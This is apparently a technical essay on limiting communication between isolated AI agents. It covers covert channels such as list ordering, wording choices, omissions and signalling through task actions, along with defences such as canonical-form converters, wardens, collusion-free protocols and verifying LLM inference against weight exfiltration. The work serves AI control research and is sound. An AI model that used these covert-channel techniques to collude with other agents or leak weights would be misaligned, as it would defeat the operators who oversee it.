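The proof would work for any response to K, helpful or not. Looking at whether B does better is useful because an operator can measure it. If B restarts the right server 20 times out of 20, the odds against luck are about a million to one, so either B's observations depend on A or A was not the only one who knew.

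In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the pair of agents never got the answer when their stores were private, which fits the claim. The converse does not hold, because the agent that found 77 in place of its own 52 had observed something that depended on another agent and got no benefit. The claim also doesn't specify how much information must be shared. B needs a single bit to choose between two servers, and other tasks need far more.

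### Borderline cases

A third party who merges results may also send back revised tasks. Suppose A reports that a function needs an extra input, and the merger tells B to supply it. B's instructions now depend on what A found, so there is a channel from A to B, even if the merger is a person who reads everything carefully. This arrangement resembles Rushby's encryption device, in which influence may pass only through a checkpoint. B learns nothing about A if the merger comments on B's work without regard to A's, or sends every agent the same reminder at a fixed time. But if the merger sends the reminder as soon as A finishes, B can tell when A finished.

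Two agents can match their actions without a channel by observing the same outside event. Suppose A and B both read a cloud provider's status page, see that a service is down, and switch to a backup. Their actions match because of something that happened after they separated. But B would have seen the outage without A, so this is not a channel between them, and the outage is not something only A knows. Similarly, two agents with clocks can both act at noon without either telling the other the time.

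The answer changes if A can affect the event. A page that displays its visitor count lets A signal by visiting, and an agent that floods a service with requests may cause the outage that the other agent sees. An operator who gives both agents access to the same source therefore has to check how reading the source affects it, as well as whether the agents can write to it.

Finally, B may predict what A will do by simulating it. If both run on the same model and B has A's instructions, B can consider what it would do in A's place. B would make the same prediction if A did nothing, so the simulation is not a channel, but it may be accurate enough for the two to divide up a task. Aharon and colleagues saw a crude version of this. Models often explained that they had chosen the first option because another model would probably do so too. That reasoning fails if the other model sees the options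 in a different order, because only A knows the order in its own copy.

Simulating A doesn't tell B what A has found. For example, B can work out what A would do if file 37 turned out to be corrupt and what A would do if it didn't, but not which happened. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so B may know exactly how likely each of A's choices is and still predict the wrong one, unless the two share a random seed.

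### What a shared world adds

The corrected claim covers when agents need a channel, but not how much they gain from one. *SwarmWorld* (2026), an experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares agents that share a world with agents that search alone. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo*, a Vietnamese news report on the study, describes a simulated map of 72 by 54 squares, with raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and minerals, where storms, droughts and pollution occur periodically. The researchers placed 200 identical agents on the map and gave them no roles. The agents had to find materials, build devices and write programs to control them, to help the environment withstand these shocks better.

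There were four conditions:

- In the first, agents shared the map and could talk, post notes, teach, trade and edit each other's programs.
- In the second, the researchers removed the talking, notes, teaching and trading. Agents could still inspect devices that others had left behind and copy their programs.
- In the third, agents could not copy programs or inherit skills either, and could not see who had made a device. They could notice only physical changes, such as a shrinking supply of material or a new machine.
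- In the fourth, 100 agents worked in 100 separate worlds, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

The third condition is the most useful here because the agents share little besides the physical world. For the final test, the researchers removed the agents and exposed their machines to a series of disasters with nobody to repair them. The score reflects how much service the machines maintained throughout. The shared world averaged 0.0446, about 25% higher than the independent search's 0.0356.

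This baseline is demanding because it takes the best of 100 attempts, but it discards whatever the other worlds produced. A third party that combined good machines from several worlds might have done better, narrowing the gap without giving the agents a channel to each other. The 25% is therefore an estimate of what sharing a world adds to this kind of independent search, which may not be the best kind available.

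The advantage also depended on the goal. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry on the study, shared worlds produced a wider and more resilient range of technology, but isolated search remained competitive for the single strongest device. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper's conclusion that the results support "a bounded form of swarm advantage". This is roughly what we would expect from the corrected claim. An agent can look for one excellent device alone, and somebody else can compare the results afterwards, but to fill a gap in a network of machines, it has to know which machines the others have built.

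Envisioning notes that most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing device, not when another agent told it something. Soha describes a case in which an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. The first device served as the channel, because it let the second agent respond to a choice that the first had made after they both started.

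*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a similar result from a physics search, in which a swarm outperformed isolated agents that had the same brief, quota and tools. The paper attributes this to breadth, to recombining ideas and to agents building on each other's findings. Only some of this needs a channel. Isolated agents can also try many different things, and a third party can recombine their ideas at the end, but an agent cannot build on another's finding during the search without learning of that finding.

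Access to other agents' work doesn't guarantee an advantage, though, because reading it takes effort. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents could study procedures their peers had developed, but doing so used tokens, the units of text that a model processes, from the same budget as their own work. The agents did build on each other's skills. But when they decided for themselves when and from whom to learn, they did no better as a group than independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

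## How much information a cooperative task requires

B needs one bit from A to always know which of two servers to restart. If an operator accepts some mistakes, A can send less. Information theory gives the minimum A must send for any level of accuracy, and the operator can compare that with how much the agents' shared state can carry.

### The minimum rate

Suppose there are 100 sites with two servers each, and at every site one of the two has failed, with equal probability. A sees all the failures and sends B a single message. B then restarts one server at each site. Let X be the server that failed at a site and Y the server that B restarts there. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, proved that to make X and Y match as often as the operator wants, A must send at a rate of

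R ≥ I(X; Y)

bits per site. Over enough sites, any rate above this minimum is also sufficient.

If B restarts the right server 90% of the time, someone who sees only B's choice still has H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about which server failed. (H is the function that gave the capacity of Millen's machine.) Identifying the failed server takes one bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per site. The rate rises to one bit if B must always be right and falls to zero if 50% is good enough, because B can then toss a coin.

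The figure of 0.53 bits per site is lower than what the obvious method uses. If A reports 80 of the 100 sites and B guesses the other 20, they reach 90% using 0.8 bits per site. The table compares the two.

| Correct restarts | Minimum, bits per site | Reporting some sites and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

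A can use fewer bits by describing several sites at once. Suppose the servers at each site are numbered 1 and 2, and the sites are in groups of three. For each group, A reports which number failed more often, and B restarts the server with that number at all three sites. B is right at all three a quarter of the time and at two of them otherwise, which averages 75%. This takes a third of a bit per site, compared with half a bit for reporting half the sites and guessing the rest. Larger groups get closer to the minimum.

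Counting the possible failure patterns shows why there is a minimum. The failures at 100 sites can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns. Any one list of restarts has ten or fewer mistakes for about 1.9 × 10¹³ of those patterns. To guarantee that level of accuracy, B therefore needs at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ different lists to choose from, and A needs 56 bits to pick one. That is 0.56 bits per site, falling towards 0.53 as the number of sites grows. Cuff and colleagues note that this is Claude Shannon's rule for lossy compression, which stores a picture or a sound in fewer bits by tolerating some errors.

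Two agents need even less information to avoid doing the same task. Suppose that in each round A receives one of 100 tasks at random and B must choose a different one. Cuff and colleagues show that this requires at least log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits per round, whereas naming A's task would take 6.6 bits. A and B can get close to the minimum by preparing a numbered list of plans, each assigning B a random task for every round. Over 690 rounds, about one plan in 1,000 never clashes with A's tasks. A finds such a plan and sends its number, which takes ten bits or slightly more, compared with almost 4,600 bits to name all 690 tasks.

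The list of plans is a common cause, and it greatly reduces what the agents must send later. The list can be fixed, because a shared source of randomness does not lower the minimum any further. But the scheme also requires A to know all its tasks in advance. Agents that learn their tasks one at a time and must act immediately need more than the minimum. If only one site has a failed server, A can't send 0.53 bits about it, only a whole bit or nothing.

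With three agents, comparing them two at a time can underestimate how much communication a task requires. Suppose A receives a 0 or a 1 at random, and B and C must each choose 0 or 1 so that the number of 1s among the three is even. If B and C choose well, the values of any two agents look like unrelated coin tosses, so the mutual information between any two is zero. A must still send one bit per round in total, to B, to C or divided between them, so adding up the mutual information between pairs would miss the team's need for a channel.

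### Signalling through the task's own moves

So far A has been able to send a message separate from its actions. In the card game bridge, partners may not tell each other what they hold, but they hear each other's bids. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, point out that a player may open with a bid of one club to tell their partner that they have no dominant suit, rather than to win the contract. The bid is still a move in the game, so a player who uses it as a message has to accept its effect on the play.

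Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, analysed repeated games in which one player knows more than the other and must give up some payoff to share the information. They had introduced the simplest case in an earlier paper, *Online Matching Pennies* (2003). A fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, players A and B simultaneously call heads or tails, and they win the toss only if both are right. A knows the entire sequence of tosses in advance and B knows none of it. They can agree on a strategy before A sees the sequence, but once play begins they learn only each other's calls and the results.

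If A calls every toss correctly, B learns nothing about the tosses to come and is right half the time, so they win half the tosses. They also win half if A always calls the result of the next toss and B repeats that call one toss later, because B is then always right but A is right only half the time.

Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, describes a simple scheme that does better by taking the tosses in pairs:

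- B makes the same call for both tosses of a pair, namely the result of the second one.
- On the second toss, A calls correctly. B is right too, so they win.
- On the first toss, A calls the result of the second toss of the next pair. This tells B what to call for that pair.

They win the first toss only if B's call and A's signal both happen to be right. These events are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the probability of winning is 1/4. Their average probability of winning over the pair is (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8. One extra toss at the start lets A send the first signal.

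In the pairing scheme, A sometimes gives up a toss that the two could have won. Groups of three reduce this loss because A can usually signal on a toss that B will get wrong anyway. B calls the majority result for the whole group. Three times out of four, one result differs from the other two, and A uses that toss to signal the next group's majority. B sees the results, so B can tell afterwards which call was the signal. If all three results are the same, A has to signal on the third toss and risk losing it. The average share of tosses won rises to 17/24, or about 0.71.

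The best possible average is about 0.811. Cuff and Zhao give a condition that explains where the limit comes from. If X is the result of the toss, and A and B now stand for the two players' calls, a strategy is possible only if

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

The left side measures how unpredictable A's call remains to someone who knows the result and B's call. The right side measures how much B's calls reveal about the results, which B can have learned only from A. If A always called correctly, the left side would be zero and B could learn nothing about the results. The idea behind such conditions is that the second player cannot use more information than the first sends (Wittur 2018, *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*).

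The condition also fixes the number. It is equivalent to requiring that, once B has called, at least one bit of uncertainty remains about the result and A's call taken together. These can combine in four ways, one of which wins. If it has probability x and the other three are equally likely, the best strategy satisfies

H(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 = 1

which gives x = 0.811. (Cuff and Zhao's introduction has .82, but their own condition leads to the lower figure, which is also Finch's.) At this optimum, A calls wrongly on about one toss in eight, and on half of those B is wrong as well. A's calls give B about 0.45 bits per toss, enough for B to be right 87% of the time.

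With a separate link of 0.45 bits per toss, A could call every toss correctly, and the two would win 87% of them. They win only 81% when A has to signal through its moves. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) explains the general reason. A sender that communicates through actions has to choose them for the task as well, whereas signals on a dedicated link only have to communicate.

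Cuff and Zhao show that the optimum stays the same if B never sees the results of the tosses and has only A's calls to go on, although the strategy must be quite different. Finch also describes a version in which each player has to match one coin but knows only the results of the other player's coin. Without signalling, each would be right half the time, and the best strategy raises this to about 80%. So each player can use their scored calls to pass on information the other lacks.

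AI agents with no separate means of communication can still communicate through their work, if one can see what another does. An agent that knows which of two faults is more serious could tell another by fixing that one first. It loses nothing by doing so if it would have chosen that order anyway, but otherwise it loses whatever advantage the other order had.

### What a small shared memory adds

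In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, each agent in the pair lacked one number that the other could work out. In some runs, the missing number was the remainder when a six-digit number is divided by 97. The remainder was never zero, which left 96 possibilities, so each agent needed at most 6.6 bits from its partner. In other runs, the missing number was the sum of a six-digit number's digits, which carries about 4.8 bits because mid-range sums are more common than very high or low ones. The agents almost always got the answer with this information and never got it without it.

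Some of the nine models that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested wrote an intermediate result in every run, and others never did. The researchers also tested four models with the partner's number already in the store, and all four retrieved it. A larger store would not help a model that never writes anything down.

*CoAct* describes a design in which a team of agents shares a small memory. Each agent works in the usual loop of reasoning and tool use. Agents may freely use tools that change nothing, such as search, and post short messages to the shared memory when they find something relevant to a decision. They must jointly choose any action that changes the shared environment or is visible outside it.

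*CoAct* tests its design on mathematical reasoning, web research, financial analysis and user-assistance tasks that involve changing stored information. It reports better results than three alternatives: a single agent, several agents working in parallel without communicating, and a team that communicated without a fixed structure. The design also used fewer tokens on communication than free discussion did. The parallel agents also had several attempts, so their worse results suggest that the channel helped. But *CoAct* adds both a memory and a joint decision, so this comparison cannot show how much the memory alone contributed. Larger teams and more capable models did not always do better.

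This is evidence that agents can cooperate well with brief messages. But even a brief message in ordinary English can carry hundreds of bits, so the evidence does not extend to a channel that can carry only a few.

### Spare capacity

Spare capacity is what a channel can carry beyond what the task needs:

spare capacity = C − R

where C is the channel's capacity and R is the minimum rate for the task, both measured over the same period. If A can send one bit about each site and B has to be right at 90% of them, the spare capacity is 0.47 bits per site. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, an entry of 100 characters, at eight bits each, would have room for 800 bits, of which the task needs fewer than seven.

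When the agents signal through their moves instead of a separate channel, their spare capacity is how much they can tell each other without making the result worse. Cuff and Zhao ask how much two trading systems that want to move market prices together could communicate through the timing of their trades without hurting their profits. In the coin game, players at the optimum can't communicate anything extra without winning less often, but players who win 71% of tosses can, because they could move to a better strategy and use the improvement to send other information while still winning 71%.

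In principle, an operator could trim a channel until it can carry only as much information as the task needs. Any other traffic would then displace information the task needs and make the work worse. Suppose A can send only 0.53 bits per site and uses 0.1 of them for an unrelated message. The remaining 0.43 bits allow B to be right at most 86.6% of the time instead of 90%. Trimming would not block the message, but the operator could measure the drop in accuracy.

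B's success rate also varies by chance, though, so a drop of 3.4 percentage points reaches twice the standard error only after about 300 sites. By then A has sent B 30 bits, enough to pick out one of a billion possibilities. The operator also has to know that these agents normally succeed 90% of the time on these sites, and that nothing else has made the task harder.

Trimming also assumes that the agents use the channel as efficiently as possible. If the target is for B to be right at 90% of the sites, an operator who expects A to report some sites and B to guess the rest would allow 0.8 bits per site. Agents that know a better code can reach the same accuracy with 0.53 bits, which leaves 0.27 bits per site for other messages. If the operator allows only 0.53 bits and the agents use the simple method, B will be right at about 77% of the sites. The limit would then do the most harm to agents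 that did not intend to send anything else.

Another problem with real tasks is that the amount of information they require varies. Suppose an agent has nothing to report 99 times out of 100, and then finds a bug that takes 1,000 characters to describe. At eight bits per character, it needs an average of 80 bits per report, but 8,000 for that one. If the operator allows 8,000 bits every time, 99% of the capacity is unused, but if the operator allows only 80, the agent needs 100 reporting periods to describe the bug. An agent could save unused capacity for long reports, but it could also use it for something else.

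Often nobody knows in advance how much information a task requires. To calculate I(X; Y), the operator has to know what A might find, how likely each possibility is, and which responses by B would be acceptable. This is easy for failed servers but hopeless for a task like writing a compiler, where the agents discover most of the problems as they work. If an operator could list what the agents would have to tell each other, they could put much of it in the agents' instructions, and the agents would have less to communicate.

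Agents could still collude over a channel that carried only the information their task requires, because that information may have other uses. Suppose server 2 also logs the agents' actions. When A reports that server 2 has failed, B learns from that one bit both which server to restart and that its own actions will not be recorded until it restarts it.

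## Choices that do not affect the work, and canonical forms

Much of a channel's spare capacity lies in choices that make no difference to the task. Suppose agent A searches 100 source files for an outdated function, finds it in 20 of them, and gives agent B a text file listing those 20 so that B can replace the function. B only needs to know which files to change, so the order of the names doesn't matter. Twenty names can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. If A and B have agreed beforehand what the orders mean, A can choose one to tell B something else.

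In general, if k versions of a work product are equally useful, the choice between them can carry up to

log₂ k

bits. For the order of 20 names, that is about 61 bits, or seven characters at eight bits each with a little left over. The choice carries the full amount only if B can tell all the versions apart and A uses them equally often. A can also reveal something without meaning to. If A lists the files in the order it found them, B can see where A started looking.

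This file offers other spare choices. A name can begin with "./", which only means "in the current folder", and a line can end with an invisible space. This gives A four equivalent ways to write each line, which adds two bits per line, or 40 in total. If A can also set the file's modification time to any second of the past day, that adds another 16.4 bits and brings the total to 117.5.

### Converting work to a canonical form

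An operator can remove these choices by placing a converter, which is an ordinary program, between A and B. This takes four steps:

1. Define which versions are equivalent. Here, two lists are equivalent if they name the same files.
2. Choose one representative for each group of equivalent versions. This is the canonical form. Here it could be the plain names in alphabetical order, one to a line.
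3. Convert whatever A produces to its canonical form.
4. Give B the converted version and no access to the original.

If c(x) is the converter's output for x, the converter has to satisfy

c(x) = c(y) exactly when x and y are equivalent

A would still have a spare choice if the converter could produce different outputs for equivalent lists, and B would lose information it needs if the converter could produce the same output for lists of different files. The table shows how many spare bits remain as the converter works through A's file.

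| Stage | Spare bits left |
|---|---|
| A's original file | 117.5 |
| Names in a standard format | 77.5 |
| Names in alphabetical order | 16.4 |
| Modification time set to a fixed value | 0 |

The converter has to standardise the names before it sorts them. Computers usually sort a full stop ahead of any letter, so names that start with "./" go to the top of the list. If the converter sorted first and removed the prefixes afterwards, B would usually see one alphabetical run of names followed by another. The break between them would show which names had the prefix, so B could recover almost all of the 20 bits in the prefixes.

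The total of 117.5 bits also covers only the choices that somebody has thought of. A could, for example, list a name twice or add blank lines at the end. Writing a new file is therefore safer than tidying up the old one. The converter can go through the 100 known file names in alphabetical order and write down each one that A listed. Its output then depends on 100 yes-or-no answers, so it cannot carry more than 100 bits, whatever A puts in the original.

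The zero in the table means that A has only one correct list to choose. A can still send B information by listing the wrong files. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 files out of 100, so if nobody checks the list, it can carry up to 68.9 bits.

### Structured and unstructured work

Security researchers call a program in the converter's position a warden, after the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's story about two prisoners whose messages all pass through the warden. A passive warden only looks for hidden messages, while an active warden changes what it passes on. According to *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021), some hidden channels can adjust automatically to get past a filter. This may help if the warden has only learned to recognise the sender's spare choices, but not if it has removed them.

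In 2002, *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* introduced a measure of how much an active warden should change, called minimal requisite fidelity. This is the degree of accuracy that users still find acceptable but that destroys hidden messages. (Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.)

How well this works depends on the material. A published specification defines what each part of a network packet means, so a warden can find differences that have no meaning, such as the values of bits that receivers must ignore, and set those bits to zero. A photograph has no such specification. The warden can add noise to it, but only up to the point where people would notice, and a hidden message may survive that much noise.

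According to the 2002 paper, a warden can completely eliminate "certain" hidden channels in structured material with high assurance. A summary of the project by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) extends this to "any" hidden channel. That goes too far, because a specification shows which differences are meaningless, but a sender can still choose between meaningful values. The approach also assumes that all traffic goes through the warden.

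A's list of file names is structured. If A instead wrote B a paragraph about its findings, it would have spare choices of wording, examples and amount of detail, and no specification would settle which of them matter. If just 20 of the words each had one equally good synonym, A could encode 20 bits by choosing between them. The operator could have another model paraphrase the paragraph, but a paraphrase that kept all of A's points would also keep A's choice of which points to make.

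### One acceptable message at a time

Cryptographers have studied how to remove spare choices from protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that several parties use to compute something together. For example, a protocol for online poker can deal cards without using a trusted dealer or revealing anyone's hand. Ordinary secure protocols protect honest players from cheats but do not stop the cheats from telling each other what cards they hold.

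Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, set out to stop participants from hiding messages in a protocol's visible messages. Two earlier results seemed to rule this out: nobody can detect a hidden message if the visible messages are unpredictable enough, and a secure protocol needs unpredictable messages. Encryption, for instance, usually picks at random from many possible encodings of the same text. Lepinski and colleagues split the protocol into two stages to prevent hidden messages instead of detecting them.

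In the preparatory stage, before anyone has cards, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. Cheats can hide messages then, but they have no cards to discuss and could have agreed on anything else before they sat down. The random numbers don't change during the game. Once a player has decided on a move, only one message is valid, and the player has to prove, without revealing any cards, that they sent that message. Lepinski and colleagues call this property verifiable uniqueness. If the proof fails, the honest players stop the game.

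The result depends on several assumptions:

- Trapdoor permutations exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.
- The players can exchange sealed physical envelopes during the preparatory stage. These give each player a secret that no accomplice can know.
- The game is finite, and everyone sees every move.
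- The players have no other way to communicate, such as coughing or timing their messages.

Lepinski and colleagues proved that the envelopes, the finite game and the public moves are all necessary, because without any one of them some games have no collusion-free protocol. For agents on a shared computer, the hardest assumption to meet is that they have no other way to communicate, since they can signal to each other through the load on the processor.

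Players can still communicate through the game's own moves, as partners in bridge do through their bids. In draw poker, a player publicly chooses which, if any, of their five cards to exchange for new ones. The choice has 32 options, so it can carry up to five bits, though using it to send a message may mean discarding good cards.

### Mediators and reverse firewalls

In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (2009), Alwen, Katz and colleagues removed the need for envelopes by having each party communicate only with a mediator. They compare this to an auction held by an Israeli health fund, in which bidders sat in separate rooms and an auctioneer went from one to the next. The mediator and the sender compute each protocol message together, but only the mediator learns it. The mediator then gives every other party its own sealed digital version, which that party can't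 read. Each party learns its output from a final computation with the mediator.

A party can still send a signal by dropping out. In an earlier version of this design, a party could send about ten bits in a 1,000-round protocol by choosing the round in which it quit. Alwen and colleagues have the mediator continue with dummy messages, so the others learn only at the end that somebody quit, and not who or when. That leaves a single bit beyond the agreed output. The converter for A's list could similarly pass on an empty list whenever it cannot read A's file. B then can't distinguish a garbled file from a report that A found nothing.

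These guarantees hold only if the mediator is honest. A dishonest mediator can freely pass messages between cheating parties, although the protocol still gives honest parties the ordinary protections. The parties also need a trusted source for each other's public keys, or a mediator that behaves honestly while they set up their keys.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, a paper from 2015, address a different threat, in which somebody has tampered with a user's computer so that it leaks secrets through its messages. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from outside traffic. A reverse firewall sits in the same place but alters the computer's messages to protect its owner from the computer. It has to meet three requirements:

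- If the computer works correctly, the protocol still works.
- The protocol remains as secure as its designers intended, however the computer behaves.
- The computer cannot leak anything to the outside world through the firewall.

The firewall needs no secrets, because it works only with the messages and public information. Users can place several firewalls in a row, and only one has to be free of tampering. Later work often adds an assumption about the computer. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen note in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that researchers typically assume the tampered computer still does its part in the protocol.

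A reverse firewall can replace a message with a random equivalent instead of converting it to one fixed version. With suitable encryption, it can turn one encoding of a text into another without being able to read the text. For A's list, this would mean shuffling the names instead of sorting them, which would also remove the 61 bits, provided A cannot predict the shuffle. Sorting is better for a list that the converter can read, because it needs no secret randomness and anyone can repeat it to check the result.

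Lepinski and colleagues' protocols would fail against a tampered computer because, as Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out, the computer could leak its secrets during the preparatory stage. For the same reason, an operator who wants to fix an agent's random choices in advance has to do so before the agent has learned anything worth passing on.

### Checking a language model by recomputing its output

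Language models have a version of verifiable uniqueness. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a sampler picks one using numbers generated from a random seed. Several tokens are often plausible, so the sampler's choice can carry information. But anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked.

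Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model and hides the weights, bit by bit, in its responses to users. Their defence has three parts:

1. A trusted system logs every prompt, response and seed.
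2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged responses and recalculates which token the seed prescribes at each position.
3. Security staff investigate when the tokens differ by more than honest variation would explain.

Checking a response takes much less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the positions at once. The operator also does not need to check every response. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

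Honest servers don't always produce the prescribed token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can change slightly with the order of the calculations, which can vary with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, that small change can decide which one is chosen. The token differed from the prescribed one at about 2% of positions. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatch in between 41% and 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. A verifier that required an exact match would therefore reject a large share of honest work.

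Rinberg and colleagues instead work out which tokens the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept k tokens at a position, the server can hide at most log₂ k bits there, the same formula as for the order of a list. Without any check, a response of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry almost 8,600 bits. If the verifier accepts two tokens at 2% of the positions and only one everywhere else, the response can carry at most ten bits.

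The measured bound is looser than in this idealised case. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, the verifier reduced what a server could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. This would slow theft by a factor of at least 200, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That factor assumes that an unchecked server could fill all its traffic with stolen data. A server that has to keep its responses readable already leaks data much more slowly, so checking would slow it by a smaller factor. However, 0.5% is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attacks to achieve much less.

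The verifier's false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is 100 times lower. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token response would trigger up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, while about one such response in 20 would trigger one at the lower rate.

False alarms also accumulate over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues took one version of the classifier and raised an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. They chose this rule themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the results. Nearly every series of 250 honest responses triggered an alarm. Their own method adds up evidence over many responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the prompts and the server's software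 stay the same. It still missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over all 250 responses. They conclude that leaks at such rates might be too slow to steal a whole model, but could still be used to steal small secrets.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing what remains with a fixed rule, such as having the server always take the alphabetically first of the plausible tokens. This would be a canonical form for a single token, although honest servers would still sometimes differ on which tokens count as plausible.

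The defence relies on an honest verification server, complete logs, a sample the attacker can't predict, random seeds the attacker can't influence, and no side channels such as timing. It detects hidden messages after they have been sent, unless the operator holds back each response until it passes verification.

Recomputation only shows whether the server ran the model correctly, which is a more important limit for isolated agents. Rinberg and colleagues say it offers no protection if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. If an agent's model orders a list of 20 names to send a signal, an honest rerun with the same prompt and seed will produce the same order. The converter removes that order whether it came from the model, the sampler or chance.

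### Limits of canonical forms

File names are easy to put in a standard form, but no converter can recognise every pair of programs that do the same thing. Suppose a program runs another program, P, with its output hidden and then prints "done". It behaves the same as a program that runs forever and prints nothing exactly when P never finishes. Comparing the two programs' canonical forms would therefore show whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

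The converter can still remove many spare choices if it uses a narrower definition of equivalence. It can standardise the spacing, put the functions in alphabetical order and delete code that never runs, as long as it can show that each change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. It will fail to recognise some equivalent programs, so A keeps some spare choices.

For a restricted task, an operator can go further with a fixed template. Suppose A has to write a function that grants or refuses access based on four yes-or-no conditions. The converter can run A's function on each of the 16 possible combinations, with a time limit, and give B a table of the answers. Two functions that give the same answers produce the same table, however differently A wrote them. With 20 conditions, though, the table would have more than a million rows.

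A task often has several good solutions that are not equivalent. One program may be faster and another use less memory, so replacing one with the other would change the work. If five designs are all acceptable, the choice between them can carry 2.3 bits, and a large program can involve dozens of such decisions. If A makes 30 decisions, each between two good options, it has 30 bits to use.

The operator can set a rule for choosing among solutions, such as taking the shortest program that passes the tests. This has little effect if A submits only one program, because nobody knows what shorter ones exist. The operator can do better by having ten isolated agents each submit a program and picking one at random from those that pass. If all ten pass, A's program reaches B only one time in ten, so A's choice can carry at most a tenth as much information on average, provided the other nine agents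 don't know what A wants to tell B. The drawback is that the operator has to run ten agents to get one program.

Standardising can also remove something useful. Renaming every variable in a program to v1, v2 and so on closes a large channel, but B may rely on the names to understand the code. Renaming the entries in Abrahamsson and colleagues' scratch store would have destroyed the convention the two agents used to find each other's results.

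When the order of a list carries useful information, a template can put that information in a separate field. For example, if B should fix the most urgent files first, sorting A's list alphabetically would remove the order B needs. The template could keep the names in alphabetical order and let A mark each file as high, medium or low priority. For twenty files, these marks can carry up to 31.7 bits, about half as much as an order A chooses freely. Whether three levels are enough depends on the task.

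Even with a perfect canonical form, A can change the content. The operator can stop A from adding false entries by checking that every file on A's list contains the outdated function, but A can still leave files out. With 20 files to report, there are about a million possible selections, so A's choice can carry up to 20 bits, although B will then miss the files that A omitted.

A second isolated agent can further reduce how much information A can send B by omitting files. Suppose agent C searches the same files, and the converter gives B every confirmed file that either A or C finds. A can then hide a file only if C misses it too. If C finds each file 90% of the time and A cannot tell which ones C will miss, A's omissions can carry at most two bits on average instead of 20. B also gets a more complete list.

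## What one-way pipelines prevent

Standardising A's work limits how much A can tell B. An operator can also arrange that B tells A nothing. In a one-way pipeline, each agent's output reaches later agents, and nothing returns to earlier ones. Suppose a researcher gathers material, a writer turns it into a draft, and a checker compares the draft with the material. The policy is:

| May influence | Researcher | Writer | Checker |
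|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | | yes | yes |
| Writer | no | | yes |
| Checker | no | no | |

Each "no" requires noninterference in one direction only. The operator can check this by applying the purge test twice. The first test deletes the checker's commands to see whether they affect the writer. The second deletes both the checker's and the writer's commands to see whether either agent affects the researcher.

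The policy is transitive because every agent may influence all those after it. Rushby showed that transitive policies are exactly the policies of multilevel security, the military scheme in which information may move up from unclassified users to secret ones but not down. The researcher corresponds to the lowest level and the checker to the highest.

As Gligor notes, some channels that are covert under a policy of complete separation become authorised when the policy allows communication in one direction. For example, a writer that hides a message to the checker in its file names violates complete separation but not the rules of a one-way pipeline. The operator has fewer channels to look for, but only because the policy no longer forbids the others.

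One-way flow can protect earlier agents from later ones, as well as keeping later agents' secrets. In an example from Gligor, a trusted user runs a payments program that contains hidden malicious code. A less trusted user who can signal to that code can make the program issue cheques. A pipeline blocks this kind of signal, so a compromised checker can't give the researcher instructions. But if the researcher copies malicious instructions from a web page, those instructions can reach every agent after it.

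### What it costs when B can't ask

The index problem, a standard example from the mathematics of communication, shows how much honest agents can lose in a one-way pipeline. Agent A holds a million bits, and agent B needs one of them, but only B knows which one.

Suppose agent A has a string of a million bits, and agent B needs the bit at a position that only B knows. If B can ask first, it sends the position, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A replies with the bit, for a total of 21. If only A can send messages and B must always be right, A has to send a million bits. With one bit fewer, at least two of A's possible strings would produce the same message, and B would give the wrong answer for one of them if it needed a bit where they differ.

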